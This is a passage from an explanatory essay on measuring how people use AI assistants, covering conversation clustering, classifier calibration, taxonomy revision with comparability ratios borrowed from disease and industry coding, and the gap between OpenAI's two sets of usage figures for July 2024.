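Tamkin and colleagues also used Clio to look for mistakes in Anthropic's safety classifiers, which flag conversations that may break the company's rules. They clustered a random sample of conversations and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet score how concerning each one was, from 1 to 5. For each cluster, they compared the average concern score with the share of conversations the classifiers had flagged.

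The correlation between concern and flag rates across clusters was 0.71, which means that differences in concern account for about half of the variation in flag rates. The clusters where the two measures disagreed were more useful than the overall figure, because they pointed to particular kinds of conversation.

| Flagged too often | Flagged too rarely |
|---|---|
| Advice on job applications and CVs | Translations of sexually explicit text |
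| Programming questions related to security or networks | "Uncensored" novels with extreme sex and violence (60% flagged) |
| Combat statistics for Dungeons & Dragons | "Unconstrained" role-play on sensitive themes (31% flagged) |
| Choosing profile pictures | |

Tamkin and colleagues suggest that CVs set off the classifiers because they are full of personal details, which also appear when somebody is tracking or targeting a person. Clustering revealed this pattern, which might not have been visible in a list of individual errors.

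This comparison assumes the concern score is correct, but that score comes from a language model too. If the model and the classifiers both miss a kind of harm, they will agree on its cluster and the comparison won't reveal the error. Averages can also hide errors within a cluster. Suppose 100 of 1,000 conversations in a cluster are harmful and the classifiers flag 100 others. The flag rate would match the rate of harm even though every flag was wrong. A high correlation also doesn't show that the classifiers flag enough conversations. If they caught exactly a tenth of the harmful conversations in every cluster, the flag rate could still correlate perfectly with the rate of harm.

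The same method works for ordinary categories. If the provider calculated the share of "health" labels in each cluster, the questions about sick pets from the earlier example would stand out as a cluster about vets and dog food with a share of 50%. Somebody could then read the cluster and change the category's definition.

### Report a standard list beside the clusters

Anthropic's Economic Index maps Claude's traffic to O*NET, a standard list of job tasks, and also publishes clusters of requests. The June 2026 edition shows why both are useful. Work requests made at night or on weekends lean towards tasks from better-paid occupations, with a smaller share from lower-paid jobs such as telemarketing and clerical work. Anthropic can report this because O*NET tasks, unlike the clusters, are linked to occupations with known wages.

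The request clusters include uses that a list of job tasks would miss. People ask for sleep advice mostly in the few hours before dawn, and requests for something to watch, read or listen to are most concentrated in the evening. Someone who asks for advice because they can't sleep isn't doing a job, so no occupational task describes the request well.

Anthropic notes that it can't be sure of users' occupations. The tasks describe the request rather than the person, so a tenant who asks about her summons could easily get a label meant for lawyers. The analysis of night and weekend work would then count her conversation as evidence of well-paid work, unless another classifier had already labelled it as personal.

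The standard list also makes different periods and companies easier to compare. Anthropic (2026) based its March edition, *Learning curves*, on conversations from 5 to 12 February. An analyst can compare a task's share in that sample with its share in a later one, whereas clusters formed separately for each edition wouldn't match. The choice of dates still matters, because Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 at about the time of the February sample, and people may use an assistant differently while they try out a new model.

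Counts and colleagues also used this design, labelling M365 conversations with both O*NET activities and their own categories. This let them compare M365 with ChatGPT, and they found that people use M365 relatively more for making decisions and solving problems. They caution that the two studies used somewhat different classifiers and prompts.

A standard list also brings assumptions from its original purpose. Editing documents made up about 22% of the activities M365 users wanted help with, far more than its estimated share of work in the industries studied. Counts and colleagues think this is because O*NET treats editing as an official part of only a few jobs, although office workers of all kinds do it.

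They also excluded activities below 0.05% of the total, in case these were false detections. This is sensible because false positives badly distort rare categories. But an activity missing from their results may be uncommon rather than absent, and this could be true of some of the 140 banking activities, out of 238, that they list as not present.

### Mix text patterns, embeddings and definitions in one tree

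Dar (2026), in *Taxi*, describes a system that combines several methods within a single taxonomy. It analyses records of AI agents' work, which consist of steps such as running a search or reading a file. The categories form a tree, and at each level the system uses one of three methods to decide where a step goes:

- **Text patterns.** A step goes into the first category whose pattern matches its text, such as a particular error message. This costs almost nothing, but steps that match no pattern stay where they are.
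- **Embeddings.** A step goes to the nearest cluster centre, so every step with an embedding gets a category.
- **Written definitions.** A model similar to Jev, the classifier discussed earlier, chooses between definitions or answers "none of these". The step moves down only if the model is confident enough.

A provider can narrow the traffic with methods that use little compute before running one that uses more. To find court papers, it might start with a pattern for phrases such as "you are hereby summoned" or "case number". It could then cluster everything the pattern missed and use written definitions to separate court papers from landlords' letters in the relevant clusters.

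Each level can also missort conversations. If three levels each sort 95% of conversations about court papers correctly, only about 86% reach the right category. Text patterns would probably work less well on chat than on Taxi's data, because agents repeat the same tool names and error messages, while people describe a summons in many different ways.

Dar demonstrates the mixed tree on 10,515 runs in which four AI models judged security warnings about computer code. A tree built only from text patterns showed what the agents were doing, such as tracing where data came from. The mixed tree, which used patterns at the top and k-means below, showed what the code was about. It also showed that all four models were right only about a quarter of the time on certain warnings about web pages and network security. They were almost always right about code they had identified as third-party or not in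 live use.

A pattern meant to find claims that code was safe would also match a statement that a safeguard was insufficient. A model applying the definition could distinguish between them.

Dar reports five faults that Taxi's users found in their own agents, including an expired credential that had caused failures across many unrelated runs. Most of these findings came from ordinary k-means, so they are good evidence for clustering but weak evidence for the mixed tree. Dar calls the definition-based method experimental because nobody has tested it across the whole system. The method's confidence threshold could cause trouble, since Jev sometimes gave the correct category a probability of zero in the tests described earlier.

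### The court papers, from cluster to calibrated rate

The provider can now take its own discovery through the whole process. In the first clustering run described earlier, the visible court-papers clusters contained 3,400 conversations, of which 3,300 were about court papers. Another 1,700 conversations about court papers were scattered elsewhere, though the provider doesn't know that yet.

Authorised staff read some of these conversations, along with others from neighbouring clusters about leases and landlords' letters, and write a definition:

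> **Court papers:** The user asks what a document issued by or filed with a court means, or how to respond to it. The user may paste, photograph or describe the document. General questions about the law do not count.

Two people then separately label the same 200 conversations, about half of which seem to involve court papers. They agree on 160, which gives a κ of 0.60. They disagree mostly about landlords' notices that threaten court action, so they add a sentence saying that such notices don't count unless a court document accompanies them. On 200 new conversations, they agree on 185, and κ rises to 0.85.

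To measure the rate, the provider draws a new random sample of a million conversations from accounts it set aside before the clustering run. It prompts a yes-or-no classifier with the definition, so the existing 24 categories stay unchanged. The classifier labels 5,495 conversations (0.55%) as court papers.

The provider shouldn't measure the classifier's sensitivity on the clustered conversations alone, because those resemble each other. Suppose the classifier recognises 96% of court papers like those in the clusters but only 78% of those like the scattered ones. If there are 3,300 clustered papers for every 1,700 scattered ones, its overall sensitivity is about 90%, but a test on the clusters alone would give 96%.

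Instead, the provider splits the new sample into groups by classifier score, and people read a random selection from each group. Hull and colleagues chose their calibration sample in much the same way. People can read a larger share of the high-scoring conversations as long as the provider scales up each group's result separately.

| Classifier's score | Conversations | Number people read | Court papers they found | Estimated total |
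|---|---|---|---|---|
| High (label "court papers") | 5,495 | 1,000 | 819 | 4,500 |
| Middle | 20,000 | 2,000 | 40 | 400 |
| Low | 974,505 | 10,000 | 1 | 97 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 13,000 | 860 | 4,997 |

The estimated rate is 0.50%, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.48% to 0.55%. At a minute per conversation, the reading takes one person about 27 working days. If people had read 13,000 randomly chosen conversations without a classifier, they would have found about 65 court papers, and the interval would have been about 0.38% to 0.62%.

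The low-scoring group is the only check for court papers that look nothing like the ones the provider already knows about, although it takes up most of the reading and turns up almost nothing. It also causes most of the remaining uncertainty, because finding one example among 10,000 conversations is consistent with anything from a handful to about 540 in the whole group.

The same readings show that the classifier has a sensitivity of about 90% and a specificity of about 99.9%. If it labels 0.64% of conversations next month, the Rogan-Gladen correction gives a prevalence of about 0.60%. At that rate, about 84% of the labelled conversations should concern court papers, which the provider can check by reading a few hundred of them. If only 60% concern court papers, the classifier has started to mislabel other conversations, perhaps because of a wave of parking fines, and the provider has to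 measure its specificity again before reporting any growth.

Staff can also use the 860 confirmed conversations to see what the pre-release tests lacked. They can write realistic summonses and custody orders, ask the assistant how long the user has to respond, and measure how often it gets the deadline wrong.

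## How categories are revised without losing the trend

The provider now has a definition of court papers and a calibrated rate for them, but its list still has the same 24 categories. Adding a category for court papers would change what some of the others contain, so next month's figures would not be fully comparable with this month's. Never revising the list would keep the figures comparable, but the provider would continue to count eviction summonses as general advice.

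### When a new use earns a category

The easiest test of whether a use should have its own category is its size. Court papers make up 0.5% of the provider's traffic. OpenAI has one category for data analysis and another for games and role play, and each made up 0.4% of ChatGPT messages in the study by Chatterji and colleagues, so court papers are large enough for a category by that standard.

A fast-growing use can justify its own category while it is still small. A use that starts at 0.05% of traffic and doubles every three months reaches 0.8% within a year, and a provider that waits until then to add a category has no consistent record of the rise. OpenAI's list already had categories for images when ChatGPT gained new image-generation features in spring 2025, so Chatterji and colleagues could measure the spike that April and the higher level that followed.

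For a safety team, whether a use needs its own category depends mainly on risk. It needs one if it calls for tests or safeguards that the rest of its current category doesn't. Wedding speeches could be as common as court papers, but a bad speech does little more harm than any other bad piece of personal writing. A tenant can lose her home because of a wrong answer about a court deadline, while mistakes in how-to advice rarely do that much harm.

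A dangerous use may therefore need a category while it is still rare. OpenAI tracks possible signs of psychosis or mania, which it estimates appear in 0.01% of messages. Suppose that in 20 of the provider's million conversations, people are working out how much insulin to give a relative. Even with a specificity of 99.99%, a classifier would wrongly label about 100 other conversations, so the labelled share would not track the trend reliably. But staff could read all 120 or so in two hours and use the real cases to test the assistant. For a category like this, the provider should report confirmed cases rather than trends.

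People also have to be able to apply the label consistently. The provider's two readers reached a κ of 0.85 for court papers after one change to the definition. If agreement had stayed near 0.3, nobody could have interpreted a rise in the category. When readers can't label a dangerous use consistently, the provider can usually narrow the definition to something visible in the text, such as "the user asks about a specific dose".

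### Adding, splitting, merging and redefining

A provider can revise a taxonomy in four ways, and each has a different effect on the figures it has already published.

| Operation | Example | What the chart shows | What the old totals can still provide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add | Create "court papers" | Categories that held these conversations shrink | Nothing about the new category |
| Split | Divide "how-to advice" in two | The part that keeps the old name drops | The combined share |
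| Merge | Combine "translation" and "editing" | Two lines end and a higher one begins | The full history, by adding the old shares |
| Redefine | Exclude sick pets from "health" | The share jumps under an unchanged name | Nothing exact |

Merging categories does the least damage to the trend, provided each conversation has only one label. If conversations can have several, adding the old categories' shares counts some conversations twice. Redefining a category is the most dangerous change because readers can't see it on the chart. When a provider adds a category, such as one for court papers, it should leave the earlier months blank, because readers would take a zero to mean that nobody brought court papers to the assistant in those months.

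Splitting a category can make its use appear to fall. In June, the provider's classifier labels 9.0% of conversations "how-to advice". On 1 July, the provider moves help with letters, forms and court papers into a new category, "official documents", and keeps the name "how-to advice" for the rest. In July, how-to advice makes up 6.5% of conversations and official documents 3.3%. A chart of how-to advice then shows a fall of more than a quarter in one month.

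Adding the two July figures gives 9.8%, but the implied 0.8-point growth in the old category is also wrong, because some of the official documents came from other categories, such as translation. To separate real change from the effect of the revision, the provider has to label the same conversations under both versions of the categories.

### Labelling one period twice

The provider takes 100,000 of June's conversations and runs both versions of the classifier on them.

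| Old label | New label: how-to advice | New label: official documents | New label: anything else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How-to advice | 6,300 | 2,600 | 100 | 9,000 |
| Anything else | 100 | 400 | 90,500 | 91,000 |
| Total | 6,400 | 3,000 | 90,600 | 100,000 |

Under the new version, how-to advice was already at 6.4% in June and official documents at 3.0%. So between June and July, how-to advice rose by 0.1 percentage points and official documents by 0.3.

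The same table can also extend the old series. About 98% of conversations with the new how-to label also had the old label, as did 87% of official documents and 0.1% of everything else. Applying those percentages to July's figures gives about 9.4% for the old category, a rise of 0.4 percentage points.

To convert earlier months, the provider can calculate a comparability ratio for each category:

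comparability ratio = number labelled under the new version / number labelled under the old version

For how-to advice, this is 6,400 / 9,000, or 0.71. If the old share in March was 8.6%, the converted share is 6.1%.

Using the ratio means assuming that the old category had the same mix of conversations in March as in June, which is least likely when a fast-growing use prompted the revision. Suppose that a year earlier how-to advice was at 8.0%, and only a tenth of it concerned official documents. The correct figure under the new version would be about 7.2%, but multiplying by 0.71 gives 5.7%. The converted series would show how-to advice growing from 5.7% to 6.5% over the year, when it had fallen from 7.2%.

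Relabelling stored samples from several earlier periods avoids this assumption, and a model can do it quickly. The provider also needs fresh human labels for the categories it changed, because the old and new versions make different errors. A comparability ratio links one labelled share to another but doesn't correct either for false positives.

### When the old conversations are gone

Relabelling requires the old conversations, which the provider may no longer have. Users delete chats and close accounts, and privacy rules may require the provider to discard the rest after a set time. If nothing remains from last year, the provider can only label the changeover month under both the old and new categories and use the ratio between the two counts to convert the earlier figures.

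Partial deletion can distort the trend when old conversations are relabelled, because people probably delete sensitive conversations more often than recipes. Suppose court papers made up 0.4% of traffic last year, and users have since deleted half of those conversations but only a tenth of the others. Court papers then make up about 0.22% of what is left. If this year's rate is also 0.4% and users have deleted few of this year's conversations so far, relabelling will show the use nearly doubling when it hasn't changed.

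The provider can check whether deletion has distorted the sample by running the old classifier on the surviving conversations and comparing the results with the shares it published at the time. A mismatch shows that it has, but a match is only weak evidence that it hasn't, because court papers make up too little of any old category to change its share much. It is safer to label a sample under the new version as soon as anyone proposes it, and to keep those labels after the conversations are deleted.

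### How disease and industry codes handle revision

Long before chatbots, public statisticians had worked out much of how to revise categories without losing the trend. The World Health Organization maintains the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), the standard list for recording causes of death. The United States switched from the ninth revision to the tenth starting with deaths in 1999.

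According to CDC, the US public health agency, statisticians measured the effect by "bridge-coding", or coding one year's deaths under both revisions. Anderson, Miniño and colleagues (2001) did this with a large set of death certificates from 1996 and published preliminary ratios for each cause in *Comparability of Cause of Death Between ICD–9 and ICD–10*.

The Wisconsin Department of Health Services' *ICD-10/ICD-9 Comparability Ratios for 113 Selected Causes of Death* gives a ratio of 1.19 for septicaemia, a blood infection, which means ICD-10 assigned 19% more deaths to it than ICD-9 did. Wisconsin recorded 317 septicaemia deaths in 1998. Multiplying by 1.19 gives about 377, so only a 1999 count above 377 would suggest a real increase.

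A ratio calculated for a whole population may be wrong for groups within it. CDC warns against routinely applying the national ratios to figures for a particular age group, race or sex, because causes of death differ between groups. A provider that publishes figures by country has the same problem. If people in one country bring the assistant far more official letters than people elsewhere, a global ratio of 0.71 for how-to advice will be too high for that country.

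The ICD also has a faster procedure for emergencies. WHO activated its first COVID-19 codes in February 2020 and added others during the pandemic, according to its *Emergency use ICD codes for COVID-19 disease outbreak* (2024). It acted on requests from member states, after consulting the relevant committees.

WHO could do this quickly because it had reserved codes. A note in NHS's *Chapter XXII* explains that new codes are not always accessible in electronic systems during an emergency, so the classification includes empty ones that every system already recognises. WHO assigned one of these, U07.1, to COVID-19. Find-A-Code's *International provisional assignment of new diseases of uncertain aetiology and emergency use* shows six numbered emergency codes still unused in the 2025 version of the eleventh revision.

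An emergency code can also be temporary. Zika virus disease first had the provisional code U06.9, then the regular code A92.5 from January 2019, according to WHO's *International Statistical Classification of Diseases and Related Health Problems 10th Revision*.

A provider could copy this by building a few spare labels, such as "provisional 1", into its databases and dashboards. When a discovery run finds a dangerous use, staff can assign it a spare label the same day and decide later where it belongs. A separate yes-or-no classifier should apply the label, as with court papers, so that the main list stays unchanged.

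Industry categories are instead reviewed on a fixed schedule. The United States, Canada and Mexico share the North American Industry Classification System and review it every five years, in years ending in 2 and 7. Their statistical agencies publish tables that match old codes to new ones. In the 2022 revision, the agencies stopped treating online shops as a separate kind of retailer and classified them by what they sell, because so many ordinary shops now sell online too. An analyst who didn't know about the change could have concluded from the missing category that online retail had disappeared.

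A fixed calendar lets users of the statistics prepare for a break in the series and makes it harder to time a revision to suit a particular result. But five years between revisions is much too long for chatbots, since ChatGPT is only four years old.

### A new model is a revision too

Replacing the model behind a classifier can change a provider's figures even if every category name and definition stays the same. For example, the old model might label 6.4% of June's conversations "how-to advice", while the new one labels 6.9% of the same conversations that way. This affects the chart as a redefinition would, so the provider should treat it as one and label a period with both models. It has to do this before the old model becomes unavailable, and it may not control when that happens if another company runs the model.

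A version number should therefore cover everything that can affect a label or a share:

- the list and its definitions
- the wording of the prompt
- the model
- how much of the conversation the model receives
- how the provider draws its sample and whom it leaves out

The last item is easy to forget, and it seems to explain most of a puzzle in OpenAI's own figures.

### Why OpenAI has two figures for July 2024

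Chatterji and colleagues put Writing at 36% of ChatGPT messages in July 2024. Rijo reports that the figure for the same month is 34.1% in version 3.0 of OpenAI's Signals data, released in October 2026. The shares of other groups also differ.

| Group, July 2024 | 2025 paper | Signals 3.0 | Conversation length that would explain the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | 36% | 34.1% | 8% shorter than other conversations |
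| Practical guidance | 29% | 26.1% | 14% shorter |
| Technical help | 12% | 13.5% | 14% longer |
| Multimedia | 2% | 2.0% | About the same |

The classifier is probably not responsible. According to the version 3.0 README, as quoted by Rijo, OpenAI used "the same prompts" as in the paper. The version of OpenAI's *Download data and methodology* that accompanied the first Signals release also lists the same model, GPT-5-mini, and the same ten earlier messages of context. However, Rijo counts 23 detailed labels in version 3.0, while the paper has 24. This could be a difference in counting, or OpenAI may have dropped a label, which would change the list slightly.

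OpenAI attributes the differences to sampling. The paper took one message from each sampled conversation, whatever its length. Signals samples messages directly, so long conversations count for more, "resulting in some variations in reported shares". OpenAI gave this explanation for the first release, but the README for version 3.0 also describes its sample as messages.

The last column of the table shows how much longer or shorter conversations in each group would have to be for this to explain the whole gap, assuming one topic per conversation. The numbers are believable, since fixing a program often takes many exchanges, while editing an email may take one. The figure for practical guidance is less obvious, because that group includes tutoring conversations, which can also be long.

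Different averaging periods may explain part of the gap. The paper's chart averages the previous 28 days, while Signals averages calendar months. Writing's share was falling by about one percentage point a month, so a value dated 1 July, which mostly covers June, would be about one point higher than the July average. The paper doesn't specify the day in July. Its sample ended on 26 June 2025, so its figures for "a year later" must describe June, and its starting figures may too.

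The other differences matter less or are hard to assess. Signals covers the Go plan and the paper did not, but OpenAI launched Go in August 2025, so it can't have affected the July 2024 figures. Random sampling error is about a third of a percentage point for the paper and a tenth of a point for Signals. The noise added for privacy in the first release was only hundredths of a point.

The choice of accounts could have a larger effect. OpenAI says the Signals messages come from accounts with a declared age of at least 18, whereas the paper excluded only people who said they were younger. Taken literally, OpenAI's description means that Signals leaves out everyone who never gave an age. Rijo also reports that version 3.0 raised the monthly sample from 300,000 messages to a million and restated the figures for earlier months. If OpenAI drew new messages from July 2024 to do this, it could use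 only those from accounts that still existed.

OpenAI has disclosed a cause of the two-point gap but not how much of the gap it explains. Sampling probably accounts for the largest part, followed by averaging. OpenAI could settle the question by publishing one month's shares calculated with both methods.

Restating the whole series was still the right decision, because every month in version 3.0 follows one method. In that series, writing fell by 12.7 percentage points, from 34.1% to 21.4% in September 2026. Comparing the paper's 36% with the new 21.4% would give a fall of 14.6 points, almost two of which would come from the change in method.

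The share of work messages has a similar gap in the other direction. It was 47% in June 2024 according to the paper and 51.6% in July 2024 according to version 3.0. Longer work conversations could explain this. The definition of work may also have changed, if OpenAI changed the classifier's prompt. The original prompt offered only work and not work, while Rijo describes the new classifier as choosing between work, school and neither.

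### From 333 categories to 165

The paper used 333 work-activity labels, while OpenAI now publishes figures for 165. Two publication rules probably account for the difference. In the first Signals release, the prompt still listed all 332 activities, including "Embalm corpses" and "Hunt animals", but OpenAI then combined the rare ones into a group called "Other IWA" (intermediate work activity) "for privacy and robustness". Version 3.0 also suppresses any cell based on 100 or fewer weighted requests, according to Rijo.

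This merge happens after classification, so OpenAI could reverse it as long as it keeps the detailed labels, but outsiders can't. If an activity grew past the threshold between two releases, its whole share would look new to them, and "Other" would shrink by the same amount. The rule also hides a new use while it is rare, which is when a safety researcher would most like to know about it.

### Who decides, and how often to revise

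Developers disclose little about who decides on revisions. Chatterji and colleagues adapted their topic list from a classifier that OpenAI's internal research teams used to understand how people use its products. *Download data and methodology* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) lists nine authors for version 3.0. At Microsoft, product managers supplied part of the list for M365 Copilot. These accounts identify some of the people involved, but not who may propose a category, what evidence it needs or who can reject it. WHO, by contrast, has to deal with member states and committees before it activates a code.

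A developer that controls its categories can make an embarrassing number smaller by changing the definitions. For example, it could halve its reported rate of emotional attachment to a chatbot by narrowing the definition, even if people's behaviour stayed the same. Outsiders would be able to notice the change if the developer published a version history and a month of results labelled under both the old and new definitions.

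The main argument for keeping public categories stable is that economists and regulators have only the published shares, whereas a developer can relabel its own traffic whenever it likes. OpenAI (2026) accepts this in principle, describing Signals as a "stable, transparent reference point" and promising quarterly updates that build "a consistent time series".

But a list of categories can be stable and still describe use badly. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, surveyed American workers about the tasks they use AI for. They found that measures based on chat logs "tend to over-classify chats into generic activities spanning many occupations". David Deming co-wrote both this paper and OpenAI's original study. If half of all requests fall under headings like "getting information", the share under those headings can stay steady while the uses within them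 change a great deal.

I think the public list of categories should change less often than a safety team's own labels, so a provider should keep the two separate. It could revise the public list once a year, announce changes in advance, label one month of data under both versions and publish the full conversion table. Between revisions, staff could add provisional labels whenever they find something that needs testing.

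The provider would give court papers a provisional label immediately and publish their rate and interval separately. At the next annual revision, it could add a category for legal matters, with court papers as a subcategory. The conversion table would show how many conversations came from each old category.
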